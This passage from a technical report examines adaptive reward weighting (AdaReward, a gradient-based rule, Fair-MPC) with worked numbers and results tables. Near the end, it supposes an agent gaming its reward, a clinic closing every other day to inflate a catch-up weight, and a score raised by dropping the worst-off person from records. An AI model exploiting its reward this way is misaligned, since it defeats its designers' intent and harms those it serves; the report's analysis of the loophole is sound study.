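The constant α is 0.5 when the reward is below target and 0.1 when it is above, so weights rise faster than they fall. The rule also keeps the target weight between 3 and 10 for the verdict and between 1 and 4 for the other rewards.

Suppose the verdict reward has a weight of 5, an average of 0.60 and a target of 0.95. The target weight is 5 × 1.175, or 5.88, and the new weight is 5.61. If the gap persists, the weight reaches 9.9 after seven updates. The format reward has a target of 0.99 and can't average more than 1, so its weight falls by at most 0.07 per cent per update and would take about a thousand updates to halve. In practice, AdaReward raises the weights of rewards below their targets far more than it cuts the weights of those above.

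The table shows the model's accuracy on two tests of judging ability. GDPO is the method that normalises each reward separately.

| Test and training algorithm | Fixed weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, trained with GRPO | 87.45% | 89.98% |
| RewardBench, trained with GDPO | 89.74% | 91.33% |
| RM-Bench, trained with GRPO | 83.98% | 85.64% |
| RM-Bench, trained with GDPO | 84.98% | 87.54% |

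Adaptive weights added between 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points. But if the verdict reward stayed well below its target, its weight would have been near 10 for most of training, and a fixed weight of 10 might have worked just as well.

### What these rules would do to an idle system

No experiment seems to have tested whether adaptive weights can get a system acting again after it stopped under fixed weights. Judging from the update rules, AdaReward would probably help, but the gradient-based method might not.

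In the two-district example with the gap penalty, a service weight of 0.6 leads to shutdown because it is below the break-even weight of 0.6875. Suppose the operator applies AdaReward to the service weight, with a target of serving 80 per cent of people and no bounds on the weight. While nobody is served, each update multiplies the weight by 1.28, so one update raises it to 0.77 and opens both districts. Full service exceeds the target, so the weight then falls, but by only 1.4 per cent per update. If the system always follows the best policy for the current weight, it settles into a cycle of 17 or 18 rounds of full service followed by one round of shutdown. An upper bound of 0.65 on the weight would keep both districts closed permanently.

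The gradient-based rule can strengthen the learning trap when a model fails every attempt. The reward for success then has no gradient, so its influence is zero. A penalty can still have a gradient, which gives it a positive influence and a growing weight. If each step multiplies the penalty's weight by 1.65 before rescaling, two weights that start equal become 0.92 for the penalty and 0.08 for success after five steps.

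Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between two weights stays bounded if the learning rate shrinks fast enough, but the bound may be very large. Their main tests would not have revealed this issue, because the model solved roughly 80% of the problems.

### Weights that follow the situation

*Fair-MPC* (Villa, Breschi and Tanelli, 2023) adjusts fairness penalties while a system is running. Its controller shares a limited resource among several machines, each with its own target state. At every time step, it predicts the next few steps, chooses the inputs with the lowest total penalty and applies only the first of them. One penalty is for distance from the targets. An equality penalty applies when a machine's input differs from an equal share of the available resource, and an equity penalty when some machines are much further from their targets than others.

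All three terms are penalties, yet doing nothing doesn't minimise them. With 20 units available to two machines, an idle machine is 10 units from its equal share and doesn't reach its target.

The automatic tuning sets the equality weight to 1/J, where J is 1 if the machines receive equal inputs and 0 if one receives everything. Inputs of 10 and 5 give J = 0.8 and a weight of 1.25. The equity weight follows a similar formula. Once a machine has stayed above its target for several steps, the controller halves the equality weight at every step, since equal inputs no longer help. The equality weight is undefined if one machine gets everything, because 1/J divides by zero, or if neither gets anything, because J is then zero divided by zero.

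Villa and colleagues compared this tuning with fixed penalties on two simulated machines over 20 time steps. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Controller | Reaching targets | Equal inputs | Equal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalties | 0.999 | 0.399 | 0.994 |
| Fixed fairness penalties | 0.630 | 0.584 | 0.851 |
| Automatic tuning | 0.980 | 0.441 | 0.975 |
| Automatic tuning without halving | 0.840 | 0.480 | 0.960 |

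Automatic tuning recovered most of the performance that the fixed penalties had lost, and much of the recovery came from phasing out the equality penalty. The controller with no fairness penalties still did best on both targets and progress. A smaller fixed penalty might have matched the tuned one.

Fairness penalties were more useful when resources were scarce. With 10 units instead of 20, the fixed penalties raised the score for equal progress from 0.744 to 0.876 but lowered the score for reaching targets from 0.683 to 0.464. So it makes sense for a penalty to fade once there is enough for everyone, but two small simulated machines are weak evidence for this.

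### Objections to changing weights

No rule of this kind can fix a reward made only of penalties that inaction minimises, since the earlier proof also covers changing weights. AdaReward, for example, would not raise any weight, because an idle system would meet all the targets.

A policy can also be fair when measured from the start but unfair when measured from the middle. Suppose person A receives 1 unit on Monday, and on Tuesday the system can give either 1.2 units to A or 1 unit to B. With rank weights of 2/3 for the worse-off person and 1/3 for the other, giving to B scores 1 over both days and giving to A scores 0.73. Measured from Tuesday alone, giving to A becomes the better choice, scoring 0.40 against 0.33 for B. Siddique and colleagues give a similar example for discounted rewards. They prove that the problem disappears for long-run averages if the system can always move between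 its main states, a condition that an irreversible off switch would violate.

Critics can also object that changing weights make the objective hard to state and audit. This objection is weak against rank-weighted welfare, which is a single formula that anyone can read, but much stronger against the training rules. Lu and colleagues' method changes the reward at every training step, so an auditor would need a record of the weights to know what the model had learned to optimize. AdaReward replaces four weights with sixteen settings: four starting weights, four targets, four bounds and four constants. The objection is reasonable but untested, since none of these papers examined whether people can audit the resulting systems.

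This report also has no documented case of an agent manipulating its own weights, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose a clinic earns 1 point per patient, and on each day it opens it treats 10 patients and loses 5 points in penalties. It scores 5 points a day if it always opens. If the weight on patients doubles on the day after a closure, to make up for the missed service, the clinic scores 0 on a closed day and 15 on the next. It can then average 7.5 points a day by closing every other day.

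An agent can learn this trick only if the return it maximizes includes rewards from both before and after the weights change. Both Lu and colleagues and Qian and colleagues change the weights between training updates and hold them fixed during each update. Fair-MPC's inputs affect its later weights, but the controller plans as if the weights will stay the same, so it has no incentive to manipulate them.

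Even with frozen weights, an agent can raise its score by changing who gets counted, the same loophole as with unmet demand. Suppose three people have outcomes of 0, 0.5 and 1, with weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The rank-weighted score is 0.29. If the person with nothing gives up and disappears from the records, the other two get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the score rises to 0.67. Siddique and colleagues avoid this by assuming a fixed set of users, and a designer who uses rank weights in a real service needs a fixed list too.
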